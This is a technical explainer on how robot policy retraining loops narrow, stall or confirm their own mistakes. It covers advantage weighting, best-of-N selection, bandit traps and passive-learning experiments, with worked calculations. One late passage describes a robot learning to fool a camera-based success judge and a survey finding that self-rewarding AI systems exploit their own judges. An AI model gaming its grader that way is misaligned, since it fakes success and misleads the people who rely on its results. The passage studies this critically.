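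The weights of the steps in a failed rollout depend on how the engineer calculates A. The simplest version of the method subtracts V from the return that the rollout earned, which gives every step of a failed rollout a low weight. As β shrinks, these weights vanish and the method turns into filtered cloning, so the handle's share cannot rise above two thirds in one round. If A is Q − V instead, the luck averages out, and a good approach to the cup keeps its weight even if the robot later drops the cup.

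A few actions can get enormous weights, so Peng and colleagues cap them. Amin and colleagues object that the method discards or heavily discounts much of the data, which makes it a kind of filtered imitation. Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, treats this as a benefit. His clothes-folding system, which won the simulation round of a 2026 robotics competition, uses the weights to decide how often to load each recorded moment during training. He limits advantages to between −2 and 2, so the system loads the best moments about 55 times as often as the worst and uses little computation on examples with very low weights. He ran few controlled comparisons, so it is unclear how much this choice contributed to the win.

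### Advantage conditioning

Amin and colleagues keep all the data at full weight and add a label to the policy's instructions, a method the Stanford students also applied. The label is "good" if an action's advantage exceeds a threshold and "bad" otherwise. When the robot runs, the label is always set to "good".

Failed rollouts therefore stay in the training data as examples of what to do when the label is "bad", though some of their steps can still be good. During fine-tuning, Amin and colleagues calculate the advantage from the change in estimated value over the next 50 time steps, so a sensible approach can be labelled good if the robot fumbles much later. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea without training a value function. A vision-language model scores the robot's progress on video, and the change in that score over a short stretch serves as the advantage.

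Bayes' rule shows what asking for a good action does:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid \text{good}, s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\;\frac{P(\text{good} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{good} \mid s)}$$

The factor f is the probability that the action earns the good label. If "good" means that the rollout succeeded, the result is the same as filtered cloning, and the handle's share is again two thirds. If "good" means that Q is above V, and both are accurate, only the handle qualifies, so a perfectly fitted policy would choose it every time after one round.

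*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of reweighting cannot make the policy worse if f is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. The average advantage under π_ref is zero in every state, and moving probability towards actions with higher advantages cannot lower it. The new policy's average advantage is therefore at least zero in every state, which means it earns at least as much reward as π_ref. The proof assumes correct advantages and exact fitting, which a real loop does not have.

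The threshold controls how selective the labels are. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40% of the rollout data in each round counts as good. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered the share to about 10% because the initial policy was already reliable but slow.

A second control, *guidance*, strengthens the effect of the label after training:

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid \text{good}, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right)^{w}$$

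At w = 1, this is the same as asking for a good action. If the label records success, w = 2 raises the handle's share from 67% to 80%. Guidance requires a policy that can act with or without the label, so Amin and colleagues leave the label out of 30% of training examples. Their policy produces an action by correcting random noise in small steps, as image generators do. Guidance calculates each correction with and without the label and exaggerates the difference.

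Frans and colleagues found in simulation that stronger guidance generally improved performance up to a point, after which the policy broke down. With a strict good-or-bad label based on Q and V, the factor f is either 0 or 1, so raising it to the power w changes nothing and w should not matter. The effect they found suggests that guidance also changes how an imperfectly fitted network behaves. Amin and colleagues use values between 1.5 and 2.5 where guidance helps, because higher values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

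### Sampling several actions and taking the best

In the fourth method, the policy imitates the stored data without weighting it. At each decision, the robot draws N candidate actions from the policy and carries out the one with the highest Q. Dong and colleagues call this *implicit* policy extraction, because the improvement happens when the robot chooses an action, not in the policy network. The policy learns to propose actions from failed rollouts too, and the value function learns to give the bad ones a low Q.

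If the best action has a share q of the proposals, the robot takes it with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

The handle's share is 75% with two candidates and 94% with four. With 32 candidates, the method chooses a good action 28% of the time even if that action makes up only 1% of proposals. The method can multiply an action's share by at most N, the number of candidates.

Only the order of the Q estimates matters. The robot would choose the handle just as often if the handle worked 80% of the time and the rim 79%. But if a small error in the estimates ranked the rim higher, the robot would choose the rim 94% of the time with four candidates.

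### How quickly one option takes over

Suppose a robot chooses between grasps with success rates p(a), and each round clones only the successes from the round before. Every round multiplies each grasp's share by its success rate and rescales the result. After K rounds,

$$\pi_K(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\,p(a)^K$$

With success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 and equal starting shares, the odds in favour of the better grasp after K rounds are (0.9/0.8)^K. After 10 rounds they are 3.2 to 1, so the better grasp has a 76% share. After 20 rounds its share is 91%. This assumes that the policy fits the data exactly, that engineers discard old data, and that the batches are large enough for chance not to matter.

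The next table shows the results of applying each method's formula to the same two grasps under the same assumptions, with correct value estimates. The results are calculated, not measured.

| Extraction method | Better grasp after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered cloning | 53% | 59% | 76% |
| Advantage weighting, β = 1 | 52% | 57% | 73% |
| Advantage weighting, β = 0.1 | 73% | 95% | over 99.9% |
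| Conditioning on success, w = 2 | 56% | 67% | 91% |
| Conditioning on Q above V | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Best of four by Q | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The fast methods would move towards the worse grasp just as quickly if the value function ranked it first. Filtered cloning is slow here because the grasps are almost equally good, but it relies on recorded outcomes rather than a learned ranking.

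In longer tasks, the value of an early action changes as the robot gets better at the later steps. Brun and Sun show that the factor p(a)^K then becomes the product of the action's Q-values in successive rounds. They also prove that repeated filtered cloning approaches the best performance possible with the actions the first policy sometimes takes.

A penalty that keeps each policy close to the previous one does not keep the tenth close to the first, because small changes can add up over rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies image generators retrained only on the outputs that people prefer. When people choose from very many outputs, t rounds of this retraining have the same effect as a single KL-penalised optimisation with β = 1/t. Likewise, in the two-grasp example, ten rounds of advantage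 weighting at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1.

Real loops can narrow more slowly or faster than the table shows. Keeping old data slows narrowing, and Dong and colleagues, who pool every batch, saw more varied successes with best-of-N sampling than with filtered cloning. Inexact fitting can make narrowing much faster, even before any selection for success. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) used plain cloning to train a standard noise-correcting policy on demonstrations divided evenly between different ways of doing each task. In a simulated block-stacking task with two ways, the cloned policy used one of them in 96.67% of rollouts. In a shoe-placing task with four ways, one way never appeared. On two real humanoid tasks that either arm could do, the policy always used the same hand.

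*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Robot datasets usually pair each exact observation with one recorded action. A network can memorise these pairs without learning that several actions would work in the same situation.

### Losing a behaviour by chance

Small batches can remove a behaviour even if it is as good as the others. If it has a share q of the rollouts and succeeds with probability p, the chance that none of its successes appear in a batch of n rollouts is

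$$(1 - qp)^n$$

If an agent uses a behaviour 1% of the time and it succeeds half the time, a batch of 200 rollouts has a 37% chance of containing no successful example of it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 600 rollouts. With 20 rollouts, the chance is 90%, so a loop with such small rounds needs to keep successes from earlier rounds.

Once a behaviour is missing from the training data, a policy that fits the data exactly never uses it again. In practice, the network might still produce it by generalising from similar situations, or the robot might find it again through exploration, such as random variation in its movements, but neither is certain. Amin and colleagues describe their exploration as "largely greedy", since it relies on randomness in the policy and on people stepping in. Larchenko considers limited discovery the main weakness of weighting and conditioning, because both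 only shift probability towards actions the policy already produces.

Common behaviours drift too. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) models a system that re-estimates each category's share from a limited number of samples every round. The shares stay right on average, but random errors build up. If two equally good grasps start at 50% and each round keeps 200 rollouts, their shares will typically be about 15 percentage points from 50% after 20 rounds.

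Retraining tends to narrow the spread of continuous quantities, such as the gripper's angle. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves this for a bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own samples. With 10 samples per round, the expected standard deviation falls by about 43% over 20 rounds. With 200 samples, it falls by only 2.5%, so at ordinary batch sizes retraining mainly endangers rare behaviours.

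The way a policy is updated can also make it favour one of several equally good options. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) fine-tuned a policy that could reach several equally rewarded goals. When the method allowed large changes, the policy ended up going to only one goal. Tighter limits preserved the variety but restricted how far the policy could specialise. But in a simulated reaching task in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026), every fine-tuning method kept both original behaviours.

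### When narrowing helps and when it harms

If the task and its conditions stay the same, the engineer wants the policy to narrow. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that a closely related method reaches the best policy when it represents policies exactly. It does so by narrowing the policy.

The speed of the earlier narrowing matters if conditions change. Suppose a new type of cup reduces the better grasp's success rate from 90% to 10%, while the other grasp still works 80% of the time. After 20 rounds of filtered cloning, the second grasp still has a 9% share. Its odds now grow eightfold each round, so two more rounds bring its share to 86%. After two rounds of best-of-four sampling, its share would have been about 1.5 in 100,000. A batch of 200 rollouts would almost certainly not include it, so the loop would have no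 examples of it to learn from.

For a similar reason, a policy can lose its ability to recover from mistakes. As the robot improves, it fumbles less and records fewer recoveries, so a policy trained only on recent batches may fail to recover from a rare fumble. Larchenko's initial demonstrations contained no failures or recoveries, and he found them a good basis for refining the normal fold but a poor source of recovery behaviour.

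Early narrowing can also remove an action before the robot has learned to use it well. Suppose a robot must lift a cup and then pour from it. Gripping the handle allows better pouring, but the robot is still clumsy with that grip and succeeds only 30% of the time, against 50% when it grips the rim. At those rates, five rounds of filtered cloning reduce the handle grip's share from 50% to 7%. If the robot's pouring then improves, the handle grip can recover, as Brun and Sun's theorem implies, but only if small batches have not already eliminated it.

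Finally, narrowing uses up the variation that later rounds need. For a single decision, one round of filtered cloning raises the average success rate by exactly

$$V_{k+1} - V_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_k(p)}{V_k}$$

where Var_k(p) is the variance in success rates among the actions that the policy takes in round k. With equal shares of the 0.9 and 0.8 grasps, the first gain is only 0.3 percentage points. Once the policy uses one grasp almost exclusively, the variance is close to zero and improvement stops, whether or not a better grasp exists outside the data. From the success rate alone, an engineer cannot tell a loop that has found the best grasp from one that has lost it.

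## How can a loop confirm its own mistakes?

An unlucky start can make a retraining loop lose a good action, even when its batches are large and its policy narrows slowly. Suppose a robot can pick up a cup with grasp A, which works 60% of the time, or grasp B, which works 70% of the time, but nobody knows these rates. In the first batch, the robot tries each grasp 20 times. After that, it makes 200 attempts per round with whichever grasp has the higher success rate so far, a rule called *greedy* choice.

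B will probably do better in the first batch, but with only 20 tries, it scores lower than A about 20% of the time and ties with A another 11% of the time. The effect of a wrong start depends on which estimate is wrong.

Suppose A succeeded 16 times by luck, while B succeeded 14 times, which matches its true rate. The robot uses A for the next 200 rollouts, about 120 of which succeed, so A's average falls to about 62%. B's average is still 70%, so the robot corrects its mistake after one round by switching to B.

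Now suppose A succeeded 12 times, matching its true rate, and B was unlucky and succeeded only 10 times. The gap is again two successes, and the robot again uses A for the next 200 rollouts. But A's average stays near 60% and becomes more precise with each batch, while B's stays at exactly 50% because the robot never tries B again. The greedy loop therefore uses A forever.

The robot tests an overestimate by acting on it, but an underestimate can go untested because the robot avoids that action. In about 8% of loops, B starts behind A with at most 11 successes out of 20. A's average then settles near 60% and will probably never fall low enough for the robot to try B again. Most other loops in which B starts behind correct the error, though this can take many rounds if B's first average is close to 60%.

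A few reserved trials are enough to break the trap. Suppose the engineer sets aside 5% of each round's 200 rollouts for B, which is 10 attempts. Starting from 10 successes in 20, B's expected average after r rounds is

$$\frac{10 + 7r}{20 + 10r}$$

This is 57% after one round, 60% after two and 62% after three, so B matches A after two rounds and then passes it. Luck still affects individual loops, and if the engineer keeps the same split throughout, B is ahead in about half of them after two rounds, 80% after five and 95% after ten.

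Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove how common such failures are at a minimum. They model customers who choose between two products after reading every earlier review, starting from N₀ reviews of each. If everyone picks the product with the higher average, and the products are nearly equal in quality, the probability that nobody ever picks the better one again is at least of order

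$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0}}$$

Quadrupling the number of initial reviews only halves this minimum. An older argument covered only the case in which every early trial of the better option fails. For grasp B, the chance of 20 straight failures is about 3 in 100 billion, so looking only at that case wrongly makes the problem seem negligible.

Greedy choice can work well under some conditions. Banihashem and colleagues cite proofs of this for problems where the situation varies from one decision to the next and rewards follow a simple linear pattern. The variation leads a greedy agent to try different actions without deliberately exploring. If B looks better for tall cups, the robot will try it on tall cups, and the results may improve the value function's estimates of B in general. But these proofs need strong assumptions, and varied cups and lighting do not help the robot if B looks worse in every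 case.

### How a penalty for uncertainty deepens the trap

For what they call pessimistic customers, Banihashem and colleagues use a simple version of the lower confidence bound, whose penalty shrinks as the number of trials n grows:

$$\text{score} = \text{average} - \sqrt{\eta/n}$$

A larger η means more caution. At η = 1, a fairly mild setting, the penalty covers the gap between the average and the true success rate at least 73% of the time. The table shows the unlucky start with this setting, A's expected average, and no trials reserved for B.

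| | Trials of A | Score of A | Trials of B | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first batch | 20 | 0.38 | 20 | 0.28 |
| One round later | 220 | 0.53 | 20 | 0.28 |
| Ten rounds later | 2,020 | 0.58 | 20 | 0.28 |

The gap grows from 0.10 to 0.30, although the evidence on B has not changed and A's average has not risen. With 10 attempts per round, it now takes 11 rounds of reserved trials, instead of three, for B's expected score to pass A's.

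The penalty also makes some temporary mistakes permanent. For example, if A gets lucky with 16 successes in its first 20 attempts and B gets 14, matching its true rate of 70%, then after one more round A scores about 0.55. B scores only 0.48 because its average is based on just 20 trials, so the robot stays with A. To overtake A in the long run, B would have needed 17 successes in its first 20 attempts. Without the penalty, about 8% of all loops start with B behind and get stuck on A. With the penalty, that share rises to nearly 20%, which is almost every loop in which B starts behind.

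In effect, the penalty keeps rarely tried options rarely tried. Banihashem and colleagues prove that pessimism at any level, even if the level differs between customers, leaves a minimum failure probability of the same order as greedy choice, provided the initial sample is large enough for that level. Customers who add the uncertainty term to the average fail less often, but a fixed amount of optimism still leaves some chance of permanent failure.

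### The same problem in economics, psychology and statistics

Economists found the same trap in pricing. As *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* recounts, Rothschild showed in 1974 that a monopolist who does not know how demand depends on price often faces a *two-armed bandit*, a repeated choice between two options with unknown payoffs, named after slot machines. He found that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the true demand, a result economists call *incomplete learning*.

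Rothschild's seller is not making a mistake by ending the experiments, because they cost money now and bring in money only later, so at some point another experiment is worth less than it costs. More generally, Francetich and Kreps (2023) state in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* that even an optimal decision-maker has some chance of settling on the worse option if trying one option reveals nothing about the others and future rewards count for less than present ones.

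So a loop can settle on the worse grasp without being badly designed. If B works half the time, reserving 10 attempts for it loses one success per round. If B works 70% of the time, switching to it gains about 20 successes per round. The test is worth much more to an engineer who plans 50 more rounds than to one who plans only one. Greedy choice doesn't compare these possible losses and gains.

Game theorists call the resting point of such a loop a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines it as a state in which each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs must be correct about everything that happens during play, but they can be wrong about what would happen otherwise, because the players never see those situations. The robot's estimates are similarly right about A, which it uses, and wrong about B,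 which it does not. The concept describes a state that can sustain itself, but not how often learning ends there.

Learners can come to confirm their own mistakes through the hot stove effect, a bias against options that start badly, as when a cat burned by a hot stove avoids cold ones too. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) shows that this bias falls especially on risky and new options, so an organisation can look risk-averse even if nobody in it is. Slower adaptation, imprecise choices and unreliable memory reduce the bias, but Denrell and March note that the learner then spends longer on options that really are poor. In a retraining loop, the equivalents might be smaller policy updates, some randomness in the robot's actions, or discarding old results.

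Denrell later showed that a learner tends to underestimate an option more when its payoffs vary more. In his example, the option's true average payoff is zero, but the learner's expected final average is −0.141 if payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, and −0.705 if the standard deviation is 5. More variable payoffs produce more extreme first impressions, and the learner properly checks only the good ones. A similar bias appears if the learner gives more weight to recent outcomes, so training mainly on recent batches does not avoid the problem.

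The typical learner can end up too pessimistic even if it interprets small samples correctly. Denrell considers Bayesian learners who start with a correct prior distribution over payoffs and update it according to the amount of evidence. If they collect more data after good results than after bad ones, and payoffs and priors are normally distributed, more than half of them end up with beliefs below the prior average. A minority with higher beliefs balance them out, so the average belief across learners is unbiased.

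Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a related result about the averages in the stored data. Their theorem has two conditions. First, a better record for an option must never make the learner less likely to choose it, all else being equal. Second, when the learner passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks. If both conditions hold, every option's average is too low in expectation, unless the number of samples of that option is independent of its own results.

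The smallest case is easy to check. Try A and B once each, then give a third trial to the better performer, or to A if they tie. Nie and colleagues' formulas give these biases:

$$\text{A: } -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6)(0.4)(0.7) = -0.084 \qquad \text{B: } -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.7)(0.3)(0.4) = -0.042$$

The expected averages are 51.6% for A and 65.8% for B, instead of 60% and 70%. Both are too low because a success tends to lead to another trial, which reduces the success's weight in the average, while a failure often does not.

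This is compatible with the *winner's curse*, the tendency of the best-looking option to look better than it is. In a single run, the option that currently leads has probably been lucky. But different options lead in different runs, and the average for any one named option, taken over all runs, is too low.

A downward bias can be temporary. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) simulated 200 trials of choosing among three options, 10,000 times for each selection rule. The averages for all three options were too low, even under rules designed to explore. Nie and colleagues found that the bias for the best option soon disappeared with such an exploring rule, but levelled off below zero with greedy choice because some runs got stuck on a worse option. Pooled success rates should therefore understate rarely used actions somewhat in any loop that favours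 success, but whether the error lasts depends on whether the robot keeps trying those actions.

### When fresh data do not correct a value

In the cup example, each attempt shows directly how well a grasp works, so an agent that overestimates a grasp reliably gets corrective feedback on trying it. But the main finding of *DisCor*, by Kumar and colleagues, is that an agent can lose this feedback when it learns from bootstrapped values, even if it keeps collecting new data.

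A bootstrapped training target includes another estimate, which may itself be wrong. Suppose lifting a cup can leave it at many slightly different tilts, and the value network rates them all at 0.9 when the true chance of success is 0.3. Every rollout includes the lift, but each tilt is rare and has little influence on the network. The target for the lift is the estimated value of the tilts, which is 0.9. Recording the lift another thousand times gives the same wrong target until the estimates for the tilts improve.

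Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states. Each rollout starts at the top, goes left or right twice, and collects a reward at one of four end states. Every rollout visits the top, but only some reach any given end state. The network also treats certain states as similar, so an update to one changes its values for others. If training weights states by how often the policy visits them, it updates the top state using wrong values from the states below, and those updates can spoil values that were already correct. Training on the end states first and working upwards avoids most of this and takes only a few iterations.

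They also prove a worst-case bound. For some tasks with two actions and 2^H states, the number of training iterations needed grows at least in proportion to

$$\gamma^{-H}$$

where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, every 22 additional levels multiply the bound by about ten. This happens even though the learner already has every possible transition and can represent the correct values almost perfectly, so exploration is not the obstacle. The bound concerns specially constructed tasks and doesn't show that ordinary robot tasks are this hard. But Kumar and colleagues did see signs of the mechanism in a small artificial task. For long periods of training, value errors tended to grow in the states that the policy visited more, the opposite of what corrective feedback should produce.

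The paper's remedy, also called DisCor, trains a second network to estimate how wrong each target is and gives less weight to transitions with unreliable targets. On a benchmark of ten simulated manipulation tasks learned together, its success rate was about 1.5 times that of the standard SAC algorithm. After 500,000 steps it had made real progress on seven tasks, compared with three for SAC. A more obvious remedy, training most on the transitions with the largest current errors, often did poorly, because fitting a wrong target more closely makes the estimate worse.

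Fitting V directly to recorded returns, as Amin and colleagues do, avoids this problem because the target is what happened in the rollout. Each new batch then directly informs the value estimates for the states it visits. However, this method gives up stitching, and the value function still learns nothing about actions that the robot avoids.

### Repeated policy updates on one dataset

A round of retraining often contains a loop of its own. Many offline algorithms alternate between estimating the value of the current policy and using those estimates to improve it, for thousands of updates on the same stored rollouts. This *inner loop* runs inside the *outer loop*, in which the robot collects a new batch of rollouts between rounds.

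Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe how the inner loop can magnify errors, a problem they call *iterative error exploitation*. Let ε(s,a) be the error that the fixed dataset causes in the training equation for an action, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for every policy. Bootstrapping then adds up these errors as if they were rewards:

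$$\hat{Q}^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

When the algorithm improves the policy against this estimate, it increases the true value and the accumulated error together. The errors tend to be largest where data are scarce, so the policy drifts there. The next estimate uses the same data and repeats the same errors, so they don't average out.

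Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a grid-world example with one good state, which has a reward of 1, and many bad states, whose rewards average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the data contain only one visit to a bad state, there is a 31% chance that its recorded reward was positive. With many such states, some will look good by luck. In the run they illustrate, the policy was best after one improvement step, and further steps led it towards those bad states.

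A similar pattern appeared on standard simulated robots. With recordings of a hopping robot controlled by a partly trained policy, a single improvement step scored 83.3, while an algorithm that kept iterating scored 54.2. But with recordings of a running robot taking random actions, iterating did better, scoring 16.3 compared with 6.9 for a single step. Both scores are low, but they fit the explanation. Random actions cover more possibilities, which reduces the errors, and repeated updates are better at carrying a distant reward back to earlier actions.

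Poor coverage alone could also explain the failures, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran a control. They took policies from different points in training and re-estimated their values from scratch on a separate dataset from the same behaviour policy. The squared errors still tended to grow as the policies moved away from the recorded behaviour, but the systematic overestimation disappeared. This suggests that repeatedly using one dataset caused the upward bias.

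In the outer loop, unlike the inner one, the robot runs the new policy and records the results before the next round of training. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that such fresh data prevent iterative error exploitation in online learning. So the inner loop tends to leave value estimates too high, while the outer loop corrects many of these but leaves others too low.

However, a new batch covers only what the latest policy did, so it does not correct all the inflated values at once. An inner loop that has overrated ten bad actions may choose one, learn from the failures, and choose another in the next round.

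### Untested actions, self-graded data and faulty judges

Three faults can make a loop confirm its own mistakes, and they need different remedies. In the grasp B example, the recorded outcomes are all correct, and the fault is missing data on B. Ten thousand more rollouts with A would not reveal the mistake, but a few dozen with B probably would.

A loop can also go wrong when its critic grades the same rollouts it was trained on. This can happen in advantage weighting and advantage conditioning, where the critic's grades determine which recorded actions the new policy should imitate. Suppose a poor grasp works once by luck. A large critic network can memorise that outcome and assign the grasp a value near 1 in that exact situation. The grasp then gets a "good" label and the policy learns to copy it, even though the label is based on that one lucky success and adds no independent evidence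 that the grasp works.

More trials of the grasp may help here, but the more direct remedy is to grade each rollout with a critic trained on other rollouts. The control by Brandfonbrener and colleagues gives some support for this, since their independently trained critics did not have the upward bias. Nie and colleagues examine a simpler version, in which one set of samples guides the choices and a second set, collected alongside it, supplies the averages. Those averages are unbiased, but they are noisier because they use only half the data. In short simulations of up to 40 samples, their mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than that of ordinary averages.

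The most stubborn mistakes arise when a learned judge decides whether an attempt succeeded. For example, a camera-based judge might count a cup as lifted whenever the gripper hides it from view. If the robot pushes a cup behind its gripper, the loop records a success and the next policy does it more often. The trick then appears to work in thousands of trials. Acting on an overestimate would normally correct it, but here it produces more false successes. Reserved trials and an independently trained critic wouldn't expose the error if they relied on the same judge. Somebody has to check the outcome another way, for instance by looking at the cup.

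In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find this weakness across much of the research on systems that train on their own output. They rank sources of feedback from formal checkers, such as programs that verify proofs, down to a model's assessment of its own work. Self-training works where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and code, but degrades without such checks. Systems that reward themselves learn to exploit their own judges. The survey covers a broad range of very recent work, most of it posted in 2026, so it is better evidence that the problem is widespread than of how large it is in any one system.

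These faults can also combine. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects half of B's successful grasps, perhaps because B holds the cup at an odd angle. B's apparent success rate is then 35%, so the robot stops using it. Few of the judge's decisions now involve B, so an engineer who checks a random sample of them every week doesn't notice the mistake. Reserving some attempts for B would not be enough, because the judge would reject half of those successes too. The engineer would also have to check the results of those attempts without relying on the judge.

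## What do controlled experiments show about loops that stall?

A learner gets corrective feedback only by acting on its own estimates. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney tested how much this matters by training pairs of game-playing agents on identical data and letting only one agent in each pair choose the actions. They borrowed the design from a 1963 psychology experiment in which Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

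### Two learners, one stream of data

Both agents in a pair used Double DQN, a standard algorithm that learns Q-values by bootstrapping and usually takes the action with the highest value. Their networks had the same design and trained on the same batches in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. Fujimoto and colleagues had already seen the passive learner fail in a similar test with a simulated hopping robot. Ostrovski and colleagues repeated the test on 57 Atari video games and then looked for the cause.

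The passive agents generally failed to learn well from data that were good enough for their active partners. After 100 million steps of play, the two networks gave different actions the highest value in more than 75% of states, averaged across the games. Their value estimates tended to be similar for actions the active agent usually took and to differ more for the rest. In about 12 games, the passive agent also greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

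Bootstrapping, which spreads errors from one estimate to another, made the passive agent's problem worse but was not the main cause. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by training the passive network on the active network's targets, so that both networks were fitting the same numbers. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still did badly in all but the easiest games.

Their explanation is extrapolation error. The active agent rarely takes actions that it rates poorly, so the data hardly constrain the passive network's values for those actions. The active agent gets corrective feedback when it overrates one of them, but the passive agent does not. Several further tests fit this account:

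- When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent did better relative to it.
- Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes ignored a command and repeated the last one, made no substantial difference. It added no new actions to the data.
- Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse.
- When the passive network learned to copy the active network's values for every action, including the rare ones, the gap shrank greatly and closed entirely in some games.

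### A good policy can decay on its own data

The most surprising result came from the *forked tandem*, in which Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent normally, copied it and froze the original. The frozen agent kept playing, and they continued training the copy on recordings of that play. The copy therefore started as a good policy and learned from the data it would have produced itself, yet its performance decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games. When they instead froze the stored data, which came from many recent versions of the agent, the copy declined more slowly but in much the same way.

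The decay persisted even when the copy learned by plain regression on the recorded returns, without bootstrapping. Its predictions became accurate for the actions that the frozen agent usually took. But it overestimated some rarely recorded actions, and it chose them because it picked the action with the highest estimate. So fitting returns directly keeps bootstrapped errors out of a critic, but doesn't make it safe to take whichever action the critic rates highest. Amin and colleagues' system is less exposed to this problem because it scores only recorded actions.

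*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) offers a partial explanation for the decay. It reports that a single training update on 32 recorded steps can change an agent's preferred action in a significant proportion of states. An agent that plays the game soon acts on the bad changes and unlearns them, but an agent that trains on fixed recordings mostly does not.

Ostrovski and colleagues let both agents play and mixed some of the passive agent's own experience into its training data. When that experience made up 10–20% of the data, the gap between the agents shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

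### Later tests of the tandem result

The effect has held up, but the amount of self-generated data an agent needs varies. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, ran pairs of agents on 55 Atari games and let the mostly passive agent play 10% of the episodes. That agent still did significantly worse than its partner. They also trained groups of ten different agents that pooled their experience, each producing a tenth of the data. In most games, a group member did worse than an agent trained alone on the same total amount of data. This is a warning for anyone who pools data from robots that run very different policies. The mixed pool's wider coverage probably still helped, because group members did better than the 10% agent even though their data came from more policies.

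*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, and practise inside it. Across 31 simulated tasks, passive agents generally did worse than active ones, even though the physics of a task is the same whoever collects the data. Their policies exploited errors in the model and then reached states that the data did not cover, where the model's predictions were even less accurate. Passive agents did worse still when trained only on the second half of an active agent's data, collected when that agent was most skilled. Adding 10% of self-generated data generally restored performance. Collecting new data only when the model predicted the agent's current rollouts poorly worked about as well, with an average of 5.7%.

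Language models show a related instability. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), researchers stored the answers from an online training run on mathematics problems and trained on them again. With the usual update, the repeated run drifted away from the original. This update pulls the model towards successful answers and pushes it away from the policy that produced the stored answers. The push has no effect while the two policies are identical, but once small numerical differences separate them, it drives them further apart. Maximum-likelihood training on the stored answers, a form of imitation, stayed close to the online run.

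Every round of a retraining loop contains a passive phase like those in the experiments, which ends when the new policy collects its own batch. The Atari agents were trained without pessimism or a penalty for leaving the data, so a loop that uses either should decay less. The experiments are still a reason to track how much of the training data is recent. If a loop pools equal batches, the latest one makes up 10% of the rollouts after ten rounds and 5% after twenty. Older batches may partly serve as the policy's own data, but only if successive policies behave alike.

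### How far can a robot get by imitating its successes?

Filtered cloning avoids much of this instability because it never follows a value estimate. Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) measured its other limits on five simulated tasks and two real ones in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* They ran more than 10,000 tests on real robots and collected over 100 hours of autonomous data.

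In the experiments with several rounds, each new policy was trained from scratch. Half of its training data came from human demonstrations and half from successes in the latest batch. The table gives success rates, with the two real tasks at the bottom.

| Task | Demonstrations | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can in basket | 2 | 16.5% | 45.5% | 60% | 78% |
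| Soup can in basket | 5 | 54.5% | 84% | 82.5% | 82% |
| Book in caddy | 2 | 40.5% | 40% | 37.5% | 44% |
| Book in caddy | 5 | 51.5% | 64% | 74.3% | 72% |
| Square nut on peg | 10 | 15.5% | 17% | 13% | 21% |
| Square nut on peg | 50 | 44.5% | 38.5% | 36% | 35% |
| Tape on hook (real) | 20 | 44% | 55% | 50% | – |
| Nut on peg (real) | 50 | 47% | 57% | 46% | – |

Only the soup-can policy with two demonstrations improved clearly in all three rounds. The gains on the real tasks are uncertain because with 100 tests per policy, a difference of 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The square-nut policy with 50 demonstrations got worse. In its fourth round, the robot moved the nut in 94.5% of tests but got it onto the peg in only 35%. Mirchandani and colleagues suspect that small variations in the robot's actions, harmless elsewhere, built up over the rounds and spoiled this step,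 which requires precision.

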